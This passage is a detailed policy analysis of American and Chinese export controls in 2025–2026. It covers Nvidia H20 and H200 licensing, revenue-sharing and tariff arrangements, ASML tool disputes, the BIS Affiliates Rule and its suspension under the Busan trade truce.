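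The letters let the department act within weeks on news about particular factories; Reuters had reported Hua Hong's progress only in March. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the letters as "overdue" but said they would have an effect only if they also covered shipments from the American companies' overseas subsidiaries. Even then, Hua Hong might be able to buy replacements from foreign or Chinese toolmakers. In 2022, BIS turned similar letters into industry-wide rules, but it has not always done so under the Trump administration.

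It is less clear whether the trade talks held back other tool controls. According to Miller & Chevalier, the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for closing gaps in the controls on sub-systems, the major components of chip-making tools. Later that month, a newspaper reported that BIS had been under instructions for months to avoid tough moves on China. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025).

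In February 2026, The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* described in more detail measures that the administration had shelved before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. The measures concerned telecom companies, internet routers, data-center equipment, and electric trucks and buses, but not chip-making tools. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said she did not expect more controls before the meeting because China had made clear that it would see them as a breach of the new stability.

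The Hua Hong letters went out about two months later, weeks before Trump was due in Beijing. They are good evidence that the talks had not completely frozen tool controls. They may also reflect a preference for restrictions that attract less attention than a published rule, though the press reported them within about a week and the shares of all three toolmakers fell.

Apart from the EU's September update of its control list, the allies took few steps in 2026. American lawmakers wanted the Dutch government to go further. In April, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press the Dutch over ASML's NXT:1965i machine, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

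The dispute is about overlay, which is how accurately a machine can line up one layer of a chip with the layer below, with smaller figures being better. Together, the 2023 and 2024 controls covered immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometers. Moolenaar said ASML was reviving a discontinued model that fell just outside the limits and planning to start shipping it to China as early as the last quarter of 2026. He compared the machine to Nvidia's H20 and suggested that BIS remove the upper limit on overlay if the Dutch government would not act. That would barely change the text of the American rule, but applying it to a Dutch machine against the Dutch government's wishes would be a much larger step.

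The Dutch government joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for coordinating chip and AI supply chains, on June 23, while lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would force allies to match American tool controls (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In May, it told parliament that it shared the general security concern but that each country was responsible for its own export controls.

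By late November, foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma had told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the US bill to curb ASML sales became law, his government would ask Washington not to enforce it and discuss possible countermeasures with the EU, according to Ma (2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

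## Nvidia's H20 and H200: export terms changed during trade talks

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration changed the terms on which Nvidia could sell AI chips to China five times, through a letter, a private assurance, a revenue-sharing deal, a social media post and finally a published rule. The first four changes did not appear in the regulations, and the chip limits in the EAR stayed the same throughout.

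### A chip built for the 2023 limits

Nvidia designed the H20 around the limits that BIS set in October 2023. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8), about 15 percent of the H100's. Exporters had to notify BIS about chips in a "gray zone" that began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a performance density of 3.2 for chips with the H20's TPP. The H20's performance density is about 2.9, so it fell below both thresholds, and Nvidia could sell it to Chinese data centers without a license or notification.

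The limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor reads data from its memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's 3,350. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read all the model's weights for each word or word fragment. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read those weights about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can write the answer faster despite having far less computing power.

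This advantage shrinks when a data center serves many users at once, because the chip can use each weight it fetches for several answers, so its arithmetic speed matters more. Arithmetic speed also matters more in training, so the H20 was weak for training large models but good for running them. Its ability to run models became more valuable after 2023, as developers released "reasoning" models that write long intermediate text before they answer.

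### The April 2025 letter

On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers use these magnets in motors that run at high temperatures, and China refines nearly all of the heavier rare earths in the magnets. The requirement covered every destination, like the graphite permits of 2023, but China announced it on the same day as its retaliatory tariffs on American goods, so it was almost certainly retaliation too.

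On April 9, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship the H20 to China, and on April 14 it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its rate of data exchange with other chips, or a combination of the two. BIS had in effect created a new technical test for one company without amending the EAR. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, also had to seek licenses for its China chip, the MI308.

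Nvidia first warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and supplies it could no longer use. The final charge was $4.5 billion because it reused some materials. The loss was large because Nvidia built the H20 only for the Chinese market, and customers who could buy an H100 had little use for it.

The letter was a plausible, if late, update to the export controls, though its timing also makes it look like a move in the tariff dispute. Officials had discussed restricting the H20 before the tariffs began, and the government told Nvidia it was worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, and BIS could have closed that gap for the whole industry by adding it to the published limits.

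### Letters on chip-design software

In Geneva on May 12, the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and China agreed to suspend the countermeasures it had taken since April 2. American officials soon complained that China was issuing rare-earth licenses too slowly. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for about a week because it was short of magnets.

In late May, BIS sent letters telling Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licenses to sell chip-design software to China, and Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts. The three companies supply most of the design software that Chinese companies use. Engineers need it to lay out billions of transistors and check that a chip will work. After further talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licenses, and BIS withdrew the letters on July 2.

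The restriction lasted about 40 days. Chinese chip design cannot have become much less of a security concern in that time, so these letters are much better evidence of bargaining than the H20 letter. They may have helped restart magnet shipments. They also gave Chinese chip designers a strong reason to try domestic software, since they could suddenly lose access to their American tools.

### The July reversal

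On July 14, Nvidia said the US government had assured the company it would get licenses for the H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes this as a quiet reversal three months after the halt.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the next day that the administration had made the H20 part of its agreement with China on rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the H20 as a bargaining chip in Geneva and London. A month earlier, he had told Congress that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

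David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued instead that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Lutnick made a similar argument and pointed out that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Officials may have believed these arguments, but they had applied equally in April, and the trade talks explain why officials acted on them in July.

The assurance gave Nvidia little basis for planning, because in July it still had no license and did not know what conditions one would carry. Chips ordered from TSMC take months to make, and Nvidia had to decide whether to order more based on a promise from a government that had stopped the same sales in April.

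### Fifteen percent of sales

The US government began issuing the licenses in August. In return, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China, a condition no exporter had faced before. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

The arrangement had legal problems because ECRA forbids charging a fee in connection with an export license application and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The administration could call the payment voluntary, but a company that needs a license cannot easily refuse. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation on the requirement. Exporters of other chips could not know whether the same terms would apply to them.

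The payment also weakened the security case for the control. A 15 percent share would not reduce any security risk the H20 posed, and if the chip posed none, there was no security reason to require a license.

The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying the chip. At the end of July, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Officials then questioned large companies about their orders and urged them to buy Chinese chips. Late in August, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had left the H20 out of its forecast but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

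VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call puts H20 sales for the quarter at about $50 million. Total revenue was $57 billion, according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Fifteen percent of the H20 sales would have been about $7.5 million. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that the company expected no improvement in the following quarter.

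### From announcement to rule

On December 8, 2025, about five weeks after the trade truce, Trump announced that the government would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent payment. In January, BIS issued a rule that JD Supra describes as implementing that announcement. Between the announcement and the rule, exporters knew the policy but not the conditions, and the regulations still required officials to review applications with a presumption of denial.

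Allowing H200 sales is a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200 combines the H100's processor with faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the 4,800 limit. The January rule allows case-by-case review only for chips below two limits.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
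| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Limits for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |

The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each limit. The TPP limit is less than 1 percent above the score of AMD's MI325X, which BIS named as an example of a chip that qualifies. BIS evidently chose the products and then set limits to fit them, as it had with the A100, but this time it set the limits just above the chips it wanted to allow.

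Nine months after the H20 letter, the rule added memory bandwidth to the published limits for finished AI chips. Officials use the bandwidth limit only to decide how to review a license application. Bandwidth is still not part of the test for whether a chip needs a license.

### The conditions in the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security capped the total computing power of a product that each exporter can sell to China and Macau at half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to those customers, for example, it could export up to 500,000.

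The cap also prevents Nvidia from using case-by-case review to export a chip designed only for China, which it might have done under a rule that set only technical limits. Such a chip would have no American sales, so its cap, set at half of those sales, would be zero. Because the cap counts all shipments since launch, it allows the most exports for products that have been on the American market for a long time.

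Applicants must also certify that exports will not delay any American order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The second promise is hard to check because TSMC makes chips for many customers, and an outsider cannot easily tell what it would have made instead.

An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, though the laboratory can test a sample from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

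The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries or territories. The buyer may not give military users remote access, and it needs permission from BIS to pass on a model trained on the chips to a customer it has not disclosed. These conditions are sensible in principle, but they rely on a Chinese company to report what happens inside its own data centers.

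Under the rule, a company could work out whether its chip qualified, which it could not do under the letter or the August deal. But officials can still approve one buyer and refuse another with identical paperwork, and BIS set no date for reviewing the limits.

### How the 25 percent payment works

The government collects the 25 percent as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips enter the United States for testing before they go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a parallel tariff on semiconductors used the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

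Nvidia cannot avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that exports of the same chips from outside the United States still face a presumption of denial. The testing requirement therefore serves the purpose of raising revenue as well as a technical one.

This arrangement is more carefully designed than the 15 percent deal. A tariff on imports is formally different from a tax on exports or a license fee, although a court might consider why the chips are routed through the United States. The arrangement is also more predictable, since a published tariff applies to every importer of a qualifying chip. But it ties the export rule to a tariff that the president can change separately, and a higher tariff could make the sales unprofitable without any amendment to the EAR.

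### Approvals and negotiations in 2026

Chinese companies needed permission from both governments. American approval came first but took several months. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any. On July 14, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that shipments had begun but exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters reported the same day that a unit of the telecom company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest approved for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

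BIS gave Congress a confidential list of applications and their status, so the public can read the standards in the rule but cannot see how officials apply them. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in talks with China.

The detailed license conditions were also open to negotiation. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the same committee that he received proposed conditions from Kessler around early 2026 and shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others. The Chinese companies suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter presented their position on a call with several US agencies. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority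 rather than a transcript.

Letting the buyers help revise safeguards meant to constrain them was a problem. It is reasonable to ask buyers whether they can meet a condition, because a condition that nobody can meet is effectively a ban. But American cloud companies and Nvidia's smaller competitors also had an interest in the terms, and they could not comment on a draft they had never seen.

Kessler had also pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. That would make approval depend partly on one senior official's attention, which companies cannot plan for.

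### China's import limits

On the day BIS released the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that Sacks had already described China as "rejecting" the H200.

By July, Chinese officials had told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips for training models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report by The Information that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. This split makes sense for Beijing because Chinese chips are least competitive in training, and companies running models can more easily spread the work over many slower processors.

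The first substantial deliveries came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* names ByteDance and Tencent as recipients. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. This limited their use to the buyers because Hong Kong lacked the power supply to run them.

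Chinese companies wanted H200s, but by early November their own government was the main obstacle. About 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong by then, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and some chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

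The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that revenue would equal sales of 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or they had come through other channels, or the estimate is too high.

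### The halt in November

On November 17, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia may have halted H200 sales to China for several reasons. With so many chips already waiting in Hong Kong, it had little reason to send more. BIS had released its rule on rented chips abroad a day earlier. Nvidia was also under political pressure after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, and it set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of Kress's statement, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The backlog in Hong Kong alone would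 be a sufficient commercial reason, but it does not explain why Nvidia chose that week.

Huang returned on November 23. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and saw no national security risk in his reinstatement. His return may make the halt easier to reverse.

Nvidia could not forecast these sales even a quarter ahead. In August, it assumed no revenue from data-center processors in China for the following quarter, then sold $2.4 billion worth. By November, it again assumed none. BIS had not changed the January rule, but trade was still unpredictable while Beijing controlled imports and announced its decisions privately.

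### The case for selling

The administration argues that sales help American companies stay ahead. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the January rule, Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump also mentioned jobs and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

The revenue could be large. In November 2025, Huang estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. That quarterly figure is about 13 percent of the $96.2 billion that Nvidia earned in the quarter it reported in August 2026. Licensed sales in their best quarter were less than a fifth of the $12.5 billion. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion would bring in about $600 million, or less if the customs value was below the sale price. Nvidia was also growing quickly without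 China, so it is hard to argue that it needed these sales to pay for research.

A better argument for allowing the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs with Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to Huawei chips takes time and money. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, Huawei gains customers, revenue and programmers who will improve its software. Huang has said that conceding the market would be a disservice to the United States.

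Beijing's behavior supports part of this argument. Chinese officials probably wouldn't have left their own companies short of computing power unless they took the risk of dependence seriously. But their behavior also undermines the policy. They let in chips for training, where China most needs help, and reserved the work of running models for domestic suppliers, which keeps a protected market for Huawei.

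### The case against

Opponents want to limit Chinese computing power because it determines how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve. The H200 is good at both. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* estimates that the January rule would allow exports of up to 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice as many AI chips as China could make itself in 2026. That many H200s would have about the same total TPP as 6 million H20s. Introl sells data-center services and its estimate is rough, but exports on that scale would change China's position.

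The effect so far has been much smaller. If China admitted 200,000 chips, that would be less than a quarter of Introl's figure, and known deliveries are in the tens of thousands. Opponents of the policy are more concerned about the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. These have already left the United States, so if Beijing decided to let them in, Chinese companies could have them running long before BIS could amend a rule.

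The disagreement depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or production capacity. If Huawei already sells every AI chip it can get made, H200 imports take little business from it and add to China's total supply. If it has spare capacity, imports could slow its growth. Beijing's import limits would make little sense if Huawei could never meet more of the demand, but officials may be protecting a market they expect it to fill in two or three years. H200 servers are selling for three times their earlier price, which suggests that chips are scarce in the short run and supports the opponents' case.

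Licensed chips are also only part of what China buys. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than 14 times the licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. The RTX Pro 5500 is less powerful than the H200 and complies with the export limits, so its sales depend on thresholds BIS last set in 2023.

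## The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of an export control becoming a bargaining term, because it was a published regulation and both governments named it in their accounts of a trade deal. The terms for Nvidia's chips changed mostly through letters and private assurances. BIS put the rule into effect on September 29, 2025, and China announced broad controls on rare earths ten days later. On October 30, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and their governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. They have since extended the arrangement to January 10, 2027.

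### How the rule counts ownership

Before the rule, an Entity List entry covered the organization BIS named and its branches in the same country. A legally separate subsidiary could still buy American goods unless BIS listed it too, so a listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it until BIS added that firm to the list. In the rule's preamble in the Federal Register (2025), BIS said it frequently had to issue further rules to add such firms. It concluded that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security.

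The Affiliates Rule covers any foreign company of which listed companies together own at least 50 percent. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35 percent of a firm and another owns 15 percent. Their combined stake is 50 percent, so an exporter needs the same licenses to supply the firm as to supply its listed owners. If the stakes were 30 and 15 percent, the firm would fall outside the rule, though BIS tells exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign and investigate further.

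The rule also covers companies further down the ownership chain. If the firm in the first example owns half of another company, the rule covers that company too, even though the two listed companies indirectly own only 27.5 percent of it (half of 55). When the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner facing them has the smaller stake.

BIS took the 50 percent standard from the Treasury Department's financial sanctions, reasoning that exporters already checked ownership to comply with those. The checks can still be difficult. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a buyer, but does not know how much, has to determine the size of the stake, find an exception or apply for a license. BIS can penalize an exporter for getting the ownership wrong, even in good faith. The government's screening list no longer names every restricted company, so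 searching it for a customer's name is not enough.

An affiliate can ask BIS to exclude it. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes Treasury must agree unanimously to do so, though it can add a company to the list by majority vote. BIS also issued a temporary license that allowed certain sales to affiliates until November 28, 2025.

The rule added little to the controls on the most powerful AI chips, because those controls had covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 2023. The rule mattered more for goods that need a license only because the buyer is listed, including many ordinary components and tools. The foreign direct product rule already applied to some listed companies, and BIS extended it to their affiliates. A foreign foundry that needed a license to make chips for a listed Chinese designer now also needed one to make them for a company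 that the designer half owned.

### How many companies it reached

The most widely repeated estimate of how many companies the rule covered comes from WireScreen (2025), which sells data on the ownership of Chinese companies. It counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities, compared with about 1,300 China-related names on the Entity List. Caixin (2025) put the 20,000 figure in the headline of its report on the rule's suspension. But WireScreen's total includes companies that had closed or lost their registration, so the number of possible buyers was smaller. Only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary above the 50 percent threshold.

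Kharon, another data company, expected the rule to affect thousands of subsidiaries worldwide, according to The Sun. Most were in Russia and China, but hundreds were in places such as the European Union and Britain. The Wire China found that Huawei and SMIC, two companies central to the chip controls, had more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries between them, though BIS had already listed many of Huawei's.

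When BIS suspended the rule, it estimated that it would receive 245 fewer license applications over the year, or about one for every 80 companies in WireScreen's count. Both figures could be roughly right, because many of these affiliates probably buy nothing from American suppliers, and a supplier that expects a refusal may drop the customer instead of applying. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the rule would have stopped. WireScreen and Kharon also have an interest in high estimates, because they sell the kind of screening that the rule made necessary, and the evidence supports little more precision than "thousands of companies."

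### China's controls of October 9

On October 9, 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce issued new export controls in six notices, four of them jointly with the customs authority. The controls covered five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), rare-earth technology and equipment, some lithium-battery and graphite products, and "superhard" materials such as certain industrial diamonds.

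China also claimed authority over goods made abroad, as the United States does with the foreign direct product rule. A foreign manufacturer could need a Chinese license to export a product containing Chinese rare earths or relying on Chinese technology. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* notes that the ministry had never applied its export controls in this way. The package included a 50 percent ownership rule, which the law firm calls a direct response to the American one. Part of the package took effect at once, while the four notices issued with customs were due to take effect on November 8. Companies had until December 1 to prepare for the controls on foreign-made goods.

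China's package copied the ownership rule, which shows that it was at least partly retaliation. But a national holiday took up most of the ten days after BIS issued its rule, so officials had little time to draft six technical notices. They had probably prepared much of the package already, as they seem to have done before the mineral ban of December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule gave them an occasion to use it. The two governments were also in dispute over tariffs and port fees at the time.

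On October 10, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on critical software, both from November 1. Pillsbury lists the tariff threat among the subjects of the late-October talks in Kuala Lumpur. TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reported after the Busan meeting that Washington would not impose the tariff. The software controls were never published as a rule, so BIS had nothing to suspend.

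### The terms of the deal

The two governments released no joint text. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* describes their separate accounts as generally consistent, and they agree on the central exchange. In a single item of its account, MOFCOM, the Chinese commerce ministry, said the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and China would suspend its October 9 controls, each for one year.

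The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists many more Chinese commitments. China was to buy at least 25 million metric tons of American soybeans a year through 2028 and end its investigations of American chip companies. It was also to let shipments resume from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that cars need in large numbers. The Affiliates Rule had covered Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company on the Entity List. The United States promised to cut its fentanyl-related tariff by 10 percentage points, keep higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended, and suspend its measures against Chinese shipping for a year.

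The accounts differ most on rare earths. The White House said China would issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". The Chinese ministry mentioned no such licenses and promised only to suspend the October measures. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April 2025 licensing requirement, which covers seven other rare earths, was still in force more than a year later, and that exporters still needed case-by-case approval. American officials could call this a breach of their version of the deal, but it is consistent with the Chinese version.

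Neither account mentions the performance limits on AI chips or the controls on chip-making tools. The only American export control in the deal was one that BIS had issued a month earlier. It was fairly easy to give up because few companies had reorganized their business around it and the older controls stayed in place. The rule may also have been useful in the talks because it was new and had alarmed so many Chinese companies. BIS presented it as an enforcement measure, and there is no public evidence that officials issued it to trade it away.

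### How BIS suspended the rule

BIS carried out its side of the deal with a final rule that took effect on November 10, 2025, after the Affiliates Rule had been in force for 42 days. The final rule removed the new provisions from the EAR for a year and ordered them restored on November 10, 2026. The restrictions would therefore return unless officials acted again, just as controls on the Korean factories in China would tighten if officials did not renew their yearly licenses.

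In September, BIS found the old standard inadequate and considered the new rule necessary for national security. Six weeks later, it suspended the rule without giving a reason. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) did not mention the trade deal, and BIS said only that it would continue to evaluate American security and foreign policy interests during the suspension. It did not withdraw its September finding. Chinese agencies, by contrast, said in their notices that they were acting to carry out the agreement.

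On the same day, BIS removed a Chinese unit of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic parts, from the Entity List, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025). The Chinese ministry welcomed the suspension and said the two countries would keep discussing what should happen when the year was over, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). Beijing evidently hoped for more than a one-year pause.

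China also suspended for a year part of the mineral export ban it had imposed in December 2024, a day after the Biden administration's chip package. The suspension covered the near-total ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and the tighter checks on graphite. China kept a separate ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains.

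### Two more months

Most of these suspensions were due to end around November 10, 2026. The date had not changed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Xi then visited Washington in September. *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions* (Rao, 2026) described expectations for the meeting as low.

As Xi arrived on September 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two sides had agreed to extend the truce. China's embassy had no immediate comment, and a written statement from Xi did not mention a trade deal, according to *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026). The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports that Xi confirmed a new trade arrangement the next day. The truce, which originally ran for a year, was extended by only two months.

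The two governments left the legal work until the last few days. BIS filed its extension on Thursday, November 5, six weeks after Bessent's announcement. The US Trade Representative issued its notices the next day, when Bessent also held a video call with Vice Premier He Lifeng. China announced its own extensions the following Monday, one day before its suspensions would have lapsed. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists most of the measures on both sides. China extended its suspension of the mineral ban separately, on November 24.

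| Government | Suspended measure | Suspension ends | Latest legal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule | January 10, 2027 | BIS final rule |
| United States | Measures against Chinese shipping | January 9, 2027 | Trade Representative's notice |
| China | Controls of October 9, 2025 | January 10, 2027 | Joint notice of the commerce ministry and customs |
| China | Additional tariff of 24 percent | Two months from November 10, 2026 | Tariff commission's notice |
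| China | Port fees on US-linked ships | January 10, 2027 | Transport ministry's announcement |
| China | Restrictions on 27 American organizations | Two months from November 10, 2026 | Two commerce ministry decisions |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | January 27, 2027 | Commerce ministry's announcement |

In April 2025, China had banned dual-use exports to 16 of the 27 organizations in the table and placed the other 11 on its "unreliable entity" list. Chinese companies still need permission to deal with any of the 27, but the ministry said it would approve applications that met its requirements. The Trade Representative also extended 178 exemptions from American tariffs on Chinese goods until January 10.

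The suspension of the mineral ban ends later because China originally set it to run until November 27, 2026, about two weeks after most of the other suspensions were due to end. If the truce lapses on January 10, American manufacturers will still be able to buy gallium under the suspension for another 17 days, and Beijing will still have to decide whether to extend it. According to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026), Trump and Xi plan to meet at a G20 summit, which would give them another chance to extend the deal.

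A two-month extension does little for exporters. A company that took an order in early December for delivery in February could not know whether it would need a license, because that depended on an agreement the two governments had not yet made. It still had to trace the buyer's owners in case the rule returned. Companies had done the same work in October 2025, when the rule was new, and again before November 2026. BIS could have reduced this burden by promising notice before the restrictions resumed, but the extension contains no such promise.

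The truce could also end over a tariff dispute unrelated to technology. China's tariff commission noted that the United States planned to replace emergency tariffs, which the commission said had been ruled invalid, with new ones under Section 301 of the Trade Act. It said it would adjust its own tariffs in response. If the dispute led to a wider break, the Affiliates Rule could come back into force without any new finding by BIS about the companies it covers.

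### Reports of frozen controls

The suspension is public, but several news reports, based mainly on unnamed sources, describe a broader policy of holding back controls. The *Financial Times* reported on July 28, 2025 that the administration had frozen restrictions on technology exports to protect the trade talks and help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. According to OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*, the newspaper spoke to eight people, including current and former officials, who said BIS had instructions to avoid tough moves on China.

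The FT's report of a pause in export controls is serious because it draws on eight sources, but nobody has published an order for the pause. Reuters could not immediately confirm the story, according to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025). The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters' questions, but Reuters sent them outside business hours, so the lack of a response does not show whether the report is true.

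In public statements, Bessent first denied trading chips for rare earths, but in July 2025 he and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both linked the return of Nvidia's H20 to the trade talks. The later statements are better evidence than the anonymous reports because the two officials were describing their own negotiations and gained nothing by contradicting the earlier denial. But they concern only one chip, so they do not establish that BIS had a general instruction to hold back.

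BIS's own actions also suggest there was no complete freeze, at least after the summer. It issued the Affiliates Rule, a tough measure, two months after the *Financial Times* story. In October 2025, it added 26 organizations to the Entity List, 16 of them in China, according to Kharon. If BIS was told to avoid tough measures, that instruction had either ended by then or allowed exceptions.

The February 2026 reports of shelved measures on telecom companies, routers, data-center equipment and electric vehicles are more specific and so easier to check. If the administration issued those restrictions soon after a summit, that would support the reports' explanation for the delay. If it never issued them, officials may have dropped them for other reasons, such as cost or objections from industry. The reports cover technology controls generally and do not name an update to the chip limits, so they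 are only indirect evidence that the truce delayed one.

The public record shows that, as part of a trade deal, the administration suspended a control that BIS had called necessary. It also shows that the administration withdrew the letters on chip-design software during trade talks. These actions make it plausible that officials stopped work on further rules, but that claim still depends on anonymous sources.

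### Did Washington promise no new controls?

Neither government's account of the Busan deal includes an American promise not to impose new export controls. The White House listed the measures the United States would suspend or extend, with dates for each. The Chinese ministry's account is equally specific about the Affiliates Rule and the shipping measures. It also refers to American "positive commitments" on investment and other areas, without giving details. Officials may have given private assurances, but the published terms left BIS free to tighten the chip limits immediately.

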